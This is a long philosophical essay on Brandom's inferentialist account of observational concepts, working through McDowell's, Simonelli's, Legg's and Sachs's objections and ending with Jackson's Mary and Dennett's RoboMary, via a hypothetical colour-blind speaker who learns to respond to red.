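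According to Brandom, "It looks green" expresses the same inclination as "It is green" but holds back the commitment. He uses this to explain why John can be wrong about whether the tie is green but apparently not about whether it looks green to him, a difference that impressed Descartes. If John has not committed himself to anything, he has nothing to be wrong about. Holding back the commitment also explains why nobody says that a tie looks to look green, since none is left to hold back. A shape can look many-sided without looking as if it had exactly 119 sides, because a speaker may trust her response only as far as "many".

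If the hatchery changed its lamps or started buying a different breed, Nell would have no idea whether to go on trusting herself. John knows something about his own reliability, so he can stop making reports when they are no longer reliable. This ability seems to be the practical value of Sellars's second condition, even if Brandom is right about what Nell's manager may say of her.

Ruth would start with an advantage over a child learning colours. If her new response went wrong under some kind of lamp, she could catch the mistake by checking it against what she already knows about red things.

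Brandom goes beyond Sellars in suggesting that learning about an error can eventually change the inclination to make it. He thinks, though he isn't sure, that he has grown so familiar with the Müller-Lyer illusion that one line no longer looks longer to him. Fodor built his case on people to whom it always does, and Brandom's tentative report about himself is weak evidence against that. John's caution doesn't depend on Brandom's suggestion, because John can be cautious even if he always feels inclined to say "green", as long as he knows when to resist.

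### Is "It looks green" a claim?

Brandom presents this account of "looks" as Sellars's own. In *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, deVries and Coates argue that Brandom misreads Sellars on two points.

The first concerns what "looks" contrasts with. Brandom compares "The apple is red" with "The apple looks red", as if they differed only in how much the speaker endorses. Sellars compared looking red with *seeing* that something is red. "The apple is red" is about an apple, not anyone's experience. "I see that the apple is red" and "The apple looks red to me" are both about the speaker's experience, but the speaker endorses what that experience suggests only in the first. deVries and Coates think that Sellars needed this contrast to show that people must understand "is red" before they can understand "looks red". A difference in endorsement could not show this, because neither full nor withheld endorsement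 comes before the other. But if "looks red" describes an experience by mentioning what it would be for something to be red, then people must understand "is red" first.

DeVries and Coates also object that Brandom calls "It looks green" a new kind of claim but then says that such remarks "are not really claims at all". They think these remarks plainly are claims. A psychology student who misstates the conditions for an illusion, and so writes that something looks a certain way when it doesn't, has written something false. People also reason from how things look. They conclude that a scarf looks red because it looks scarlet, or avoid an alley because it looks too narrow. DeVries and Coates read John as reporting that his experience is, as an experience, indistinguishable from one of seeing that the tie is green. They add that Brandom neglects the sensory side of experience, which raises a larger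 question than what "looks" means.

Brandom has since softened his position. In *Week 8 Notes*, Brandom (2019) considers the Frege-Geach point that a sentence can appear inside a longer one without anybody asserting it. Someone who says "If the tie looks green, take it outside" need not be inclined to call any tie green, and is not holding back from doing so. "Looks green" must therefore contribute some content of its own. Brandom suggests that it has a secondary descriptive content, which somehow derives from its main use in withholding endorsement, and he admits that this is only a "hand-wave".

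So deVries and Coates seem to be right that "It looks green" can be a claim. This is less of a problem for the two-ply account than it might seem, because John was already careful before he had the word "looks". In his long-winded version, he mentions only what he is inclined to say and how well he judges colours under those lights. He can decline to call the tie green without a concept of experience, even if he needs one to say how it looks.

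### Sorting without understanding

Both of Brandom's potsherd sorters respond reliably to the potsherds. The pottery expert also has the concepts but doesn't trust those responses, while the sorter who says "ping" and "pong" lacks the concepts.

Suppose someone tells the sorter to say "Toltec" and "Aztec" instead. His piles stay the same, and a visitor overhearing him might take him for an archaeologist. But he has no idea that Toltec pots are generally older than Aztec ones, or that people made either sort. If the visitor asks which of two fragments is older, he can't tell. Brandom calls such a person a kind of idiot savant about where the concepts apply. The sorter could match the expert on every fragment, and so have the same hit and false-alarm rates, but he would still have no belief that her colleagues could call knowledge.

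Brandom allows that training might produce this sort of skill for any concept at all, but he finds this hard to imagine for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as courage, cruelty and justice, if the trainee lacks all the relevant concepts. He leaves this as a question and gives little argument for his doubt, though the doubt is understandable.

If a trainer shows a man hundreds of film clips and rewards him for pressing a button at the cruel ones, he will probably learn to press it for screams and blows. He would then press it for a dentist pulling a tooth and for two friends boxing, but not for a woman at a family dinner reading aloud from her sister's diary in a pleasant voice. To do better, he would have to work out who was being hurt, whether anyone meant it, and whether there was a good reason for it. By the time he could do that reliably with new clips, he would have most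 of the concept of cruelty, whatever word he used for it. Potsherds are easier to classify because their clay and decoration can be enough to tell one kind from another.

None of this rules out that some pattern of sights and sounds would be enough. But if Brandom's doubt is justified, nobody could learn to respond to cruelty first and add the inferences later, as he thinks children do with "green". A child could still learn in the opposite order, finding out from stories what makes an act cruel and what follows from its being cruel, and only later coming to see cruelty across a dinner table without having to infer it.

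## Is it the same concept once the responses are added?

A child who learns about cruelty from stories before she can see it seems to use one concept throughout. Ruth, too, seems to keep the same concept once she can pick out red scarves by looking. Brandom has to say that she does, because otherwise Ruth would not be observing with the concept she already had.

But this leads to a dilemma. If the circumstances in which people properly report "red" are part of what the word means, then before her training Ruth had either a different concept or only part of the usual one. If they are not, she may have had the whole concept from the start, but it is unclear what made it a concept of something visible and not of some other property with a similar place in reasoning.

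### Three grades of inferentialism

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom distinguished three views of how much inference contributes to content, in a passage that Simonelli (2023) quotes in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*:

- Weak inferentialism: nothing has conceptual content unless it has an inferential role, but other things may contribute to its content too.
- Strong inferentialism: inferential role in a broad sense is enough to give a concept its content.
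- Hyper-inferentialism: inferential role in a narrow sense is enough, for concepts of every sort.

In the narrow sense, an inferential role consists only of relations between claims. In the broad sense, it also includes the circumstances in which people apply the concept without inference, and the actions that follow. Jeremy Wanderer and Bernhard Weiss illustrate the difference with a traffic light. A strong inferentialist counts the link between a visible red light and the consequences of claiming "This traffic light is red" as inferential, but a hyper-inferentialist doesn't.

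Nearly everyone accepts weak inferentialism, including many philosophers who think words get their meaning by representing things. Brandom called his own theory strong inferentialism. Jaroslav Peregrin, another inferentialist, wrote in 2014 that Brandom rejects hyper-inferentialism as "clearly untenable" for a language with empirical words. According to Simonelli, Peregrin himself holds that speakers must know how to use sentences correctly in nonlinguistic circumstances as well as in response to other sentences. Peregrin admits that the links to circumstances are not inferences in any straightforward sense.

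So strong inferentialists have to explain what Ruth was missing, and hyper-inferentialists have to explain what made hers a concept of a visible property.

### Can a rule about red things explain "red"?

Simonelli thinks that strong inferentialism cannot work at all because it is circular. An inferentialist tries to explain what it is for something to be red by giving the rules for using "red". Some of these rules connect claims, such as the rule that anyone who claims that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured. The strong inferentialist adds a language-entry rule, roughly that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to claim "The ball is red." Any English speaker knows which balls are red, but this is the knowledge that the inferentialist was trying to explain, and she has used the word "red" to explain it.

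Other theories of meaning can use "red" in the same way without fault, because a theorist who says that "red" stands for the property of being red need not say what that property is. But inferentialists want what the philosopher Michael Dummett called a "full-blooded" theory, which explains even the concepts that a language's simplest words express. According to Simonelli, they must therefore give up either the claim that rules of use fully explain the content of "red" or the claim that those rules include one about responding to red things.

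A strong inferentialist might try to describe the responses in other terms. Brandom does something like this when he argues that people with different theories can share a concept. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought electrons orbit the nucleus, and Brandom doesn't, so they would make many different inferences about electrons. But in a passage that Murzi and Steinberger quote, Brandom points out that both would respond to a bolt of lightning by applying the word "electron". He thinks we can describe this similarity in a "nonsemantic vocabulary", without first saying what the word means.

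Colour is harder to describe in this way than lightning. Surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same shade of red, and they might have little in common except that people with normal colour vision call them "red". The theorist can mention the word here without using it, which avoids circularity. But people sometimes misjudge colours, as John did when he called blue ties green under the shop's electric lights, so she would also have to specify good conditions for judging colour without using any colour words. That may be possible, so Simonelli's argument refutes the simple entry rule more clearly than it refutes every version of strong inferentialism.

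A circular explanation also doesn't show that responses are irrelevant to content. Perhaps they are a part of the content of "red" that inferentialists can't explain. Michael Kremer defended a view of this kind in 2010. As Simonelli describes it, understanding "The ball is red" involves both its relations to claims such as "The ball is coloured" and its application to particular balls that experience presents as red. The two depend on each other, but neither reduces to the other. Adapting a remark of Kant's, Kremer says that representation without inference is blind and inference without representation is empty. McDowell takes much the same position. Simonelli doesn't try to refute it, but he points out that adopting it means settling for weak inferentialism and giving up the original project.

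Kremer's remark seems too harsh if we apply it to Ruth's concept on its own, because we would have to call the concept empty. Le Verrier's concept of an unseen planet was not empty in the summer of 1846, although nobody had yet seen Neptune and recognized it as that planet. It was connected to experience through other concepts, such as those of Uranus and its orbit. Ruth's "red" is similarly connected to blood, tomatoes and the wire her electrician warned her about. Kremer's remark is more plausible about a person's concepts taken together. He might say of a single concept only that the right kind of experience adds something to it.

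### Inferring that someone sees a red ball

Simonelli chooses the other way out, and drops the rule about responding to red things. He replaces it with rules about claims that describe who can see what. Let *n* be any speaker, and suppose that someone else, the scorekeeper, is keeping track of what *n* is committed and entitled to. In a slightly simplified form, the scorekeeper reasons as follows:

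1. It is day and we are outside, so the lighting is good. (This holds unless she learns of some exception. If the lighting is good, it cannot be completely dark.)
2. The ball is red, the lighting is good, and the ball is in front of *n*. So *n* is positioned to see that the ball is red.
3. *n* is an adult human being, so *n* can perceive colours. (This also has exceptions, and the scorekeeper is not entitled to it if *n* is colour-blind.)
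4. *n* can perceive colours and is positioned to see that the ball is red. So *n* sees that the ball is red.
5. *n* sees that the ball is red, so *n* knows that it is red.

The scorekeeper treats *n* as knowing this, just as Nell's manager treated her as knowing a chick's sex, and so gives *n* the same entitlement that the strong inferentialist's entry rule did. But every premise and conclusion in the steps to that entitlement is a claim. Simonelli compares these steps to an ordinary inference about colours, such as concluding that the ball is darker than the cube from knowing that the ball is red and the cube is pink. When he states his rules, he mentions red balls only inside players' claims, so he doesn't rely on the content of "red" to explain that content.

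Simonelli offers the rules only as examples, and they need more exceptions. For example, *n* won't see that the ball is red if *n*'s eyes are shut or a box covers the ball. The steps also go from the ball's colour to what *n* knows, whereas a customer in the scarf shop wants to infer the scarf's colour from Ruth's report and her reliability. But that inference, like the others, connects only claims, so Simonelli could add it.

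Simonelli argues that Brandom meant this all along. Brandom writes of a "material inference" from the circumstances in which people apply a concept to the consequences of applying it. The premise of such an inference can be the claim that someone has a red ball in view, but not the ball itself. On this reading, a noninferential report counts as "broadly inferential" because someone other than the reporter makes the inference. This reading fits what Brandom says about reliability, but it makes him a hyper-inferentialist, which he denied being. Some of the disagreement is only about the label, because Peregrin worried about theories that leave out how people use words in observation, and Simonelli's theory includes many claims about that.

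### What could a colour-blind speaker learn?

Simonelli uses colour-blindness to distinguish being in a position to see a colour from seeing it. If *n* is colour-blind, the scorekeeper can't conclude that *n* sees that the ball is red, even if it is right in front of *n* in good light.

A colour-blind scorekeeper like Ruth could do the job perfectly well. Suppose a friend phones to say that there is a red ball in his garden. It is noon, and Ruth knows that the ball is lying in front of his neighbour, so she concludes that the neighbour sees that it is red, and knows it. If she then learns that the neighbour is colour-blind, she withdraws the conclusion. She can even apply the rules to herself, saying when she visits the garden that she is well placed to see that the ball is red but doesn't see that it is. None of these steps requires her to respond to the ball's colour.

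Simonelli doesn't discuss what would happen if Ruth acquired the response later, but his theory seems to imply that it would add nothing to her concept. If rules like these exhaust the content of "red", and mastering them is enough to grasp it, then Ruth grasped the concept completely before her training. Her grasp even included the fact that red is a visible property, because she knew how seeing something red depends on light, position and eyesight. The training would make "Ruth can perceive colours" true, so that other people could apply the fourth step to her. Brandom said that people can at first understand certain concepts "entirely" by reasoning with them, and on this view that would be literally true of Ruth and "red".

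Simonelli might not accept the second of those two conditions. Dummett held that someone who learned a full-blooded theory of a foreign language would thereby acquire its concepts. Simonelli leaves this open, and says inferentialists may be able to explain what concepts are without claiming that an outsider could acquire a whole network of them by studying the explanation. Ruth can already report heat and barking, so she isn't an outsider to the whole network. But she understands what a *visible* property is only as well as she understands "see", "light" and "dark", which get their content from further rules.

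### Where do the responses belong?

To many philosophers, a theory of meaning that contains only relations between claims seems to cut language off from the world. Simonelli replies that they expect one theory to do what requires three separate theories.

A semantic theory describes what "The ball is red" means, while an epistemological theory describes how a particular speaker becomes entitled to say it. If someone asks the speaker how he knows that the ball is red, he should answer that he can see it, and this is a good answer even if he is alone in a room with nobody keeping score. A metasemantic theory explains why words have the meanings they do, and it has to mention things other than claims. For example, people respond to balls when they use "ball" and to cubes when they use "cube", and nothing is both a ball and a cube. This helps explain why English speakers treat "ball" and "cube"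 as incompatible descriptions.

Simonelli thinks that what explains a word's rules can be very different from what the word means. He believes that, strictly speaking, nothing is red. On his view, raspberries and stop signs have other, more complicated properties that, together with facts about human beings, explain why people reason about "red" as they do. Such a mismatch is possible even if he is wrong about colour. In Churchland's imaginary community, for example, people talk about caloric but are really responding to the motion of molecules.

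On this division, Ruth's training belongs to epistemology, because it gives her a new way to become entitled to say that something is red. Her friends' responses belong to metasemantics, because they help explain why "red" has the rules that Ruth learned from them.

Murzi and Steinberger draw the boundaries differently. They treat inferentialism itself as a metasemantic view, about what gives a word its meaning. If responses to red things partly explain the rules for "red", then on their classification those responses help to determine the word's meaning, and a strong inferentialist might say that this is all she wanted to show.

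Simonelli could answer that what explains a rule need not be part of the rule. People in Britain drive on the left for historical reasons, but a learner can know the rule without knowing those reasons. This seems right about Ruth, who doesn't need to know why "red" excludes "green". The answer is less convincing for the entry rule, since the strong inferentialist thinks that "say 'red' when you see something red" is one of the rules, and that Ruth can't yet follow it without help.

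### Is seeing red already an inference?

On Simonelli's account, *n* can see the ball without inferring anything. Legg (2008) gives a more radical defence of hyper-inferentialism in *Making it Explicit and Clear*, where she argues that even seeing red is a kind of inference. She takes the idea from Charles Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism.

In the 1860s Peirce denied that people have any "intuitions", by which he meant premises that are not themselves conclusions. He argued that we can't tell just by examining a thought whether we inferred it. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and the mind fills it in from its surroundings without our noticing. Peirce thought that a sensation of colour likewise sums up a rapid series of impressions on the eye. It puts one simple predicate in place of a complicated one, as a hypothesis does.

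But the first time someone sees red, there seems to be no earlier thought about red from which to infer it. Peirce answered by imagining a triangle lowered point first into water. At each moment the surface of the water cuts the triangle along a horizontal line, which represents a thought. If the triangle is now eight centimetres deep, there was an earlier line when it was four centimetres deep, another at two, another at one, and so on without end. So there is no first line, even though there was a time before the triangle touched the water. Similarly, a person could start to think about red without having a first thought about it.

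The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that such a series is possible, not that perception works this way. Nerve cells fire in separate impulses, which makes an endless series of ever-earlier steps doubtful. Legg suggests what some of the inferences might be. A man looks at an object for a second, reasons that it gives him sensation R now, and again a tenth of a second later, and so on, and concludes that it is red. This might explain how he gets from a fleeting sensation to a lasting property, but not how he came to have a concept of R, because R is already in the first premise. In any case, what goes on in the blind spot is not reasoning from one claim to another, so Brandom can accept Peirce's evidence and still call the resulting report noninferential.

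Legg's other argument is about consciousness. Peirce imagined a man to whom red things look the way blue things look to other people, and remarked that the man's eyes would still teach him the same facts. Legg goes on to suggest that a being that made all the right inferences, but lacked the right kind of consciousness, would still have the concept. But Peirce's man can sort red things from blue ones as well as anyone. His case suggests that how red feels is not part of the concept, but it leaves open whether the ability to respond, which Ruth lacks, is part of it.

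In *Habits in Perception*, Legg calls her earlier view "naïve" and replaces it with one based on Peirce's writings of 1902 and 1903. On this account, what Peirce called a percept, which is not yet a thought, forces itself on the perceiver and triggers a judgment. The judgment points to the percept and applies a predicate such as "yellow", which Peirce compared to a composite photograph of all the yellows that have been seen. Over the years, experience and other people's corrections turn these judgments into stable habits, which give the word its general meaning. Percepts can also correct judgments. For example, someone who thinks a distant figure is holding a football will change her mind when he throws it and it glides like a frisbee.

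Legg still calls this hyper-inferentialism, but says it includes language-entry moves, which Brandom's definition excludes. It also seems to imply that Ruth's concept would gain something when she learned to respond, whereas on Simonelli's theory it would not. If the predicate begins as a composite of colours that people have seen, a person who has never picked out a red thing has nothing to contribute to it and has to rely on other people's contributions.

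### The concept, the grasp and the ability

Part of the dilemma arises because "Ruth's concept" can mean three things: the public concept that English speakers express with "red", Ruth's own grasp of that concept, and her ability to apply it to what is in front of her.

Ruth's training changes her ability but not the public concept, even if the circumstances in which people properly report "red" are part of its content. They were already part of it before her training, because other people were reporting red things and she was using their word. A blind football fan can know the offside rule as well as any referee, although he couldn't call an offside from the touchline. In the same way, Ruth can know that people properly report "red" when they see red things in good light, and can hold them to that standard. So we can accept that responses are part of the public concept's content and still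 say that she reasoned with that concept before she could respond to red things herself.

If grasping a concept means mastering its inferential role in the narrow sense, Ruth's grasp was complete. If it also means being able to follow the entry rule, her grasp was partial. Timothy Williamson, a critic of inferentialism, gives a reason not to be too strict, since he thinks no single inference is essential to understanding a word. The logician Vann McGee has argued that "If p then q; p; so q" sometimes fails, but Williamson points out that McGee surely understands "if". As Murzi and Steinberger explain, Williamson thinks a speaker must instead participate fully in the community's use of the word. By that standard it would be odd to say that Ruth doesn't understand "red", but it isn't obvious that she participates fully if she never reports a colour. Brandom, who thinks the community decides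 how much a speaker must command, could let the answer vary with the purpose. For example, an editor could trust Ruth to notice that a character's red car is green in the next chapter, but a paint shop would not hire her to match samples.

The distinction helps less with a concept that nobody has yet used in observation. Once astronomers had learned to recognise Neptune, they could for the first time properly report it on sight. If the circumstances for properly reporting something belong to the concept's content, then the content of the public concept had changed. But on Brandom's view this happens all the time. He counts every inferential connection as relevant to content, so the concept also changed in October 1846, when William Lassell found that Neptune had a moon. He thinks people can understand one another without giving a word identical roles, as long as they have enough in common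 and the skill to allow for the differences. With "electron", though, he found that much of what he had in common with Rutherford was their responses. Before her training, Ruth and her friends have no such responses in common for "red", so they have to rely on shared inferences and on responses to other things.

Another practical test of whether a concept has survived the addition of a response is whether claims made before and after the change can conflict. Galle's observation could have shown that Le Verrier was wrong, but only if both men were making claims about the same planet. If a friend tells Ruth on Monday that his door is red, she can repeat the claim. By Friday she has finished her training, and she looks at the door and says that it is green. Unless somebody has repainted it, she has to take back one of the claims. If her training had given her a new concept with an old name,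 the two claims would not conflict, any more than "She went to the bank" conflicts with "She stayed away from the river". Most people would say that they do conflict. Ruth may still understand more about "red" on Friday than she did on Monday.

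## Does observation need experience as well as a reliable response?

By Friday Ruth can tell which scarves are red, but she might do it without red things looking any different to her. Suppose she learned with glasses whose camera triggers a hum in her ear whenever something red is in front of her. At first she inferred the colour from the hum. After some months she stopped noticing the hum, and now she finds herself saying "red" as accurately as her friends do. The scarves look the same to her as before. On the two-ply account, she observes that they are red. McDowell thinks she lacks what distinguishes seeing a colour from having a lucky knack for naming it.

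### What McDowell thinks is missing

McDowell holds that when a woman looks at a green tie in good light, she has an experience in which the fact that the tie is green is itself visible to her. She needs the concept green to have this experience, because it has the same kind of content as a judgment, but she has not yet judged anything. Similarly, someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion can experience one line as longer without believing that it is. People usually accept what their experience presents, and if asked why she believes that the tie is green, the woman can answer that she sees that it is.

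McDowell contrasts the woman with an imaginary chicken-sexer to whom male and female chicks look, smell and feel exactly alike. The man is inclined to say "male", and he knows that such inclinations are usually right. According to *A myth to kill a myth?*, McDowell thinks that this gives him only an "external" reason to follow them, like the reason he might have for trusting a gauge. The woman also has the tie's colour in view.

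In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell extended this into a worry about all thought. If the world only causes people's beliefs, then only other beliefs can be reasons for or against a belief. A person could keep adjusting her beliefs to fit one another without the world ever giving her a reason to prefer one consistent set to another. McDowell compares such thinking to a wheel spinning without friction. Raw sensations can't supply the friction if Sellars was right to reject, as the Myth of the Given, the idea that merely having a sensation, without applying any concept, could justify a belief. McDowell answers that experiences already involve concepts, so they can be reasons, and that in good cases they take in facts, so those reasons come from the world.

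### "P, so P"

McDowell also thinks that inference is the wrong model of how seeing supports judgment. When John judges in daylight that a tie is green, his judgment is reasonable because the tie is visibly green. If we write this as an inference, the premise and the conclusion are the same: "The tie is green, so the tie is green." McDowell calls this a "stuttering" inference, a remark that *A Paradox of Inferentialism* (Turbanti 2019) discusses at length. Nobody can justify a belief by repeating it, so an inferentialist seems unable to explain why John's judgment is reasonable.

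Turbanti answers by separating the question of what justifies John's judgment from the question of what gives "green" its content. He grants McDowell's view on the first for the sake of argument. On the second, he points out that "P, so P" is a legitimate axiom in logic, and that its consequences depend on the other rules. In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid, so from "P, so P" we can derive "Q and P, so P", and then "P, so if Q then P", for any Q.

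In everyday reasoning about observation, new information can spoil a good inference. "John says that the tie is green, so it is green" is a good inference until we add that he is standing under the shop's electric lights. Turbanti thinks that such inferences, and the additions that would spoil them, help to fix the content of an observational concept. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that observational concepts have no inferential role worth describing. But McDowell's point was about John's reason for his judgment, and Turbanti has conceded it.

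### Brandom's reply

Brandom (2000), in *No Experience Necessary*, argues that we can avoid the Myth of the Given without appealing to experiences as McDowell does. On his account, light from a tie causes John to judge that the tie is green, and there need not be an intermediate state that presents it as green for him to accept or reject. Brandom notes that he mentions the word "experience" but never uses it in the 750 pages of *Making It Explicit*.

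McDowell wants the extra step partly to explain how John can be responsible for a judgment that the world forces on him. Brandom replies that John can be responsible for the judgment once he has it. He and other people can then criticise it in light of their other beliefs, and he may have to give it up when he takes the tie outside.

Brandom then asks what the experiences McDowell posits would explain. McDowell has to divide the beliefs people acquire on sight into those that come with a matching experience and those that don't. Brandom asks how anyone could find out which kind the physicist has when she reports a muon, and whether she might be wrong if we asked her, because someone taught her a bad theory. He says he does not know how to answer and finds little help in *Mind and World*. He suspects that the distinction has no use outside McDowell's theory.

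There is some evidence that observation needs experience as well as a reliable response. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied D.B., a patient who had lost part of his visual cortex and insisted that he saw nothing in one region of his visual field. When Weiskrantz pressed him to guess, D.B. could usually tell an X from an O there, and he was surprised to hear how well he had done. Psychologists call this blindsight. Unlike people who see something, D.B. needed prompting to use what he detected. The brain damage may have separately caused his lack of visual experience and his need for prompting, so his case doesn't prove that experience makes a response easier to use. But it suggests that asking people whether they see something can reveal a difference in what they can do.

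The philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who learns to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. The patient says he just knows there is an X there, although he doesn't see it. Ruth is in much the same position with her humming glasses, and Brandom would count both as observers.

### Which of McDowell's objections survives?

Čukljević separates two objections that McDowell tends not to distinguish. The epistemic objection is that the chicken-sexer's belief lacks the kind of justification observational knowledge needs. The semantic objection is that his belief isn't about the world in the right way to begin with.

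Čukljević responds to the epistemic objection with Goldman's example of a man who sees the one real barn among fakes. Nothing is wrong with the man's experience of the barn, but many people deny that he knows it is a barn. Čukljević asks what experience adds to the man's justification if his reliability settles whether he knows.

This argument shows that experience is not always enough, but experience may still add something, because McDowell could require both experience and reliability. The woman looking at the tie has a reason that the chicken-sexer lacks. But McDowell allows that the chicken-sexer's verdicts can count as knowledge, so on this point Brandom seems right that he and McDowell mostly disagree about words.

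Čukljević thinks the semantic objection is stronger. As he reads McDowell, the chicken-sexers do not understand what they claim to report. That is hard to believe of people who have seen roosters and know that males never lay eggs, or of Ruth, who can already see, hear and feel many things. On Brandom's more cautious reading, McDowell holds that people can learn to respond blindly to some things only because they have genuine experiences of other things. If so, Ruth's "red" can get its connection to the world from her other concepts, and the objection applies only to someone whose responses are all blind.

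*No Experience Necessary* does not answer this form of the objection, because Brandom calls the issue deep and sets it aside. He could say that the world supplies friction by causing judgments that conflict with what people already believe, as daylight did for John. McDowell would answer that causing a judgment is not the same as giving a reason for it. Brandom's reply explains how someone can correct her beliefs, but not why the judgments the world causes should be about the world.

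### Could a piece of iron observe oxygen?

Carl Sachs raised a related objection in *Intentionality and the Myths of the Given* (2014). He imagined iron bars, which already respond reliably to oxygen by rusting, gaining the ability to give and ask for reasons. Sachs argued that Brandom would have to count them as observing oxygen, although they feel nothing and have no purposes. He concluded that sentience, the capacity to feel and sense things, is not essential to observation in Brandom's account.

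In Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, a symposium on the book, Ramirez replies that rusting is the wrong kind of response. An observer has to respond by making a claim. Brandom also says that we should trust an observer only if she is sober, facing the right way with her eyes open, and not standing on her head. Ramirez takes this to show that observation depends on the abilities of a sentient body.

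Sachs concedes part of this. In the book he had treated bodily perception and reasoning as separate capacities. The philosopher Mark Lance said this would make every perceptual judgment like chessboxing, in which opponents alternate rounds of chess and boxing. Sachs now accepts that Brandom's view can include an account of specifically sentient responses. But he thinks that apes, which solve problems flexibly and correct their mistakes, have thoughts about their surroundings and do not merely respond to them.

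Ramirez is right about the bars as Sachs described them. But we can change the example so that each bar says "There is oxygen here" whenever it starts to rust, and knows what follows from saying so. The conditions Ramirez lists do not help much either, because a camera on a swivel can face the right way with its shutter open. Human observers rely on sentient bodies, but Brandom gives no reason why every observer must. McDowell (2019) makes the same complaint in *Why is Sellars's essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, that Brandom reduces sensory consciousness to a detail of how human responses happen to work.

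Čukljević imagines an artificial intelligence that meets both of Brandom's conditions and converses so well that nobody notices anything odd about it. He expects Brandom to say that whether it is "one of us" depends on how people decide to treat it. He thinks McDowell would insist that it lacks humanlike observational beliefs if it has no sensory experience.

DeVries and Coates point out that Sellars gave sensation a larger role than Brandom does. McDowell has little use for sensation as a separate ingredient of experience, and he once called Sellars's sensations "idle wheels", as deVries notes in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*. A philosopher can therefore accept that observation requires both a response and a concept without agreeing with Brandom that these are enough.

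### Is "red" different from "muon"?

Colour words cause a special problem for Brandom. McDowell, following the philosopher Gareth Evans, counts a quality as secondary if nobody can fully master its concept without also mastering talk of how things look. A blind geometer can fully understand "square", but nobody fully understands "red" without knowing what it is for something to look red.

In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom agrees about "red". He says that a speaker must be able to use "red" in noninferential reports to master it fully, but that this is not true of "mu meson". So Ruth did not fully understand "red" before her training, however good her inferences were, though she could still have had the concept and grasped it incompletely. Brandom's claim that speakers can understand certain concepts "entirely" by inference before they use them in observation may then hold for "muon" but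 not for "red". He adds that we could introduce a word just like "mu meson" except that nobody would count as mastering it until she could use it to report. This fits his view that the community decides how much a speaker must master.

What Ruth needed to learn depends on what "looks red" means. Brandom thinks that saying something "looks red" only withholds commitment to its being red. If so, Ruth masters the phrase as soon as she has both the inferences and the response, and the humming glasses are enough for that. If McDowell is right that the phrase reports an experience, the glasses are not enough.

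Sellars described someone very like Ruth. In 1961 correspondence with the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, quoted in *A myth to kill a myth?*, he imagined a blind man who has learned to talk about colours and about seeing them. When the man's eyes begin to work, words he already used meaningfully acquire a reporting role, and he can know directly what he previously had to infer. This is strong evidence that Sellars accepted the kind of conversion Brandom describes. But the man gains colour experiences and reliable responses to colours at the same time, so the example doesn't show whether the responses alone would have been enough.

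### What does Mary learn?

Frank Jackson used a similar case in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), though his argument was about experience rather than observation. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white screens. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at ripe tomatoes. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later abandoned that conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about what Mary learns.

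Many philosophers who think that all facts are physical say that Mary gains a new concept, known as a phenomenal concept. In the room she could think about the experience of seeing red only as a certain brain state or as what tomatoes cause in other people. Once she has seen red, she can think of it as *this* kind of experience, by having it or remembering it. On this view, she learns an old fact in a new way, as someone might learn that the evening star is the planet Venus.

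Derek Ball argued in 2009 that Mary needs no new concept. People can have a concept they understand badly by relying on others who understand it better, and Mary could already wonder in her room what it was like to see red. When she sees a tomato and says "So this is what it's like," she seems to be answering that question, which would be odd if she couldn't think about the same thing before. Ruth's two claims about the door similarly suggested that she kept the concept red through her training. But this shows only that Mary could think about the experience, not that she knew how it felt.

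David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow thought that Mary gains abilities and learns no fact. Lewis listed the abilities to recognise the experience when it comes again, to remember it and to imagine it. No lesson in the room could give her these abilities, just as no lecture can teach someone to ride a bicycle. Lewis allowed that she could gain them without the experience, since a sufficiently skilled surgeon might make the same changes to her brain that the experience would.

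This reply explains why Mary's books did not help her, but two objections count against it:

- Earl Conee pointed out that someone with no visual imagination could stare at a tomato and know, while she was staring, what it was like to see red. She would not need to be able to imagine it later.
- Brian Loar observed that people can reason with what they learn from experience. Mary might think, "If seeing red is like this, seeing orange is probably similar." An ability can't be the "if" part of a conditional, so she seems to have learned something that she can also use as a premise.

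These objections suggest that knowing how red looks usually brings Lewis's abilities with it but consists in something more.

### RoboMary

Daniel Dennett thinks Jackson's story misleads people because they fail to imagine how much Mary knows. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagines her captors testing her with a bright blue banana. She is not fooled, because she knows in enough detail how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system to tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing.

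In "What RoboMary Knows", Dennett replaced Mary with a robot. RoboMary is a standard model except that she has black-and-white cameras while she waits for colour ones. Meanwhile, she learns how robots of her model process colour and what colours most things are. She writes a program that colours in the pictures from her cameras. When she looks at a banana, the program puts her colour system into the state that a yellow banana would normally produce. When her colour cameras arrive, she notices no difference.

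To meet the objection that RoboMary cheats by giving herself colour experiences early, Dennett locks her colour system so that it can register only shades of grey. She then builds a complete model of an unlocked robot like herself and shows it a simulated tomato. She finds out how seeing the tomato would change the model's later reactions and dispositions, and makes the same changes to herself without entering the state of seeing red. Dennett says that when someone unlocks her colour system and shows her a real tomato, nothing about it surprises her.

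Torin Alter, among others, objected that RoboMary has used the physical facts to rebuild herself, rather than to work out what red looks like. That seems right, and it weakens Dennett's case against Jackson, who was asking what Mary could know by reasoning. But RoboMary still challenges the idea that only a past experience of red can prepare someone for the next one. Dennett thinks that if the locked robot has the same dispositions as a robot that has seen red, she has nothing left to learn. Someone who thinks there is a further fact about how red looks will doubt that matching dispositions are enough.

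### Seeing that something is red and knowing how red looks

With her glasses, Ruth has an observational concept of red in Sellars's sense, at least as Brandom understands it. That concept is about scarves, whereas a concept of how red looks is about an experience. Ruth can use the glasses for years without learning what her friends' experience of red is like. Even if she identified ten thousand scarves correctly, we would not learn whether she knew what that experience is like.

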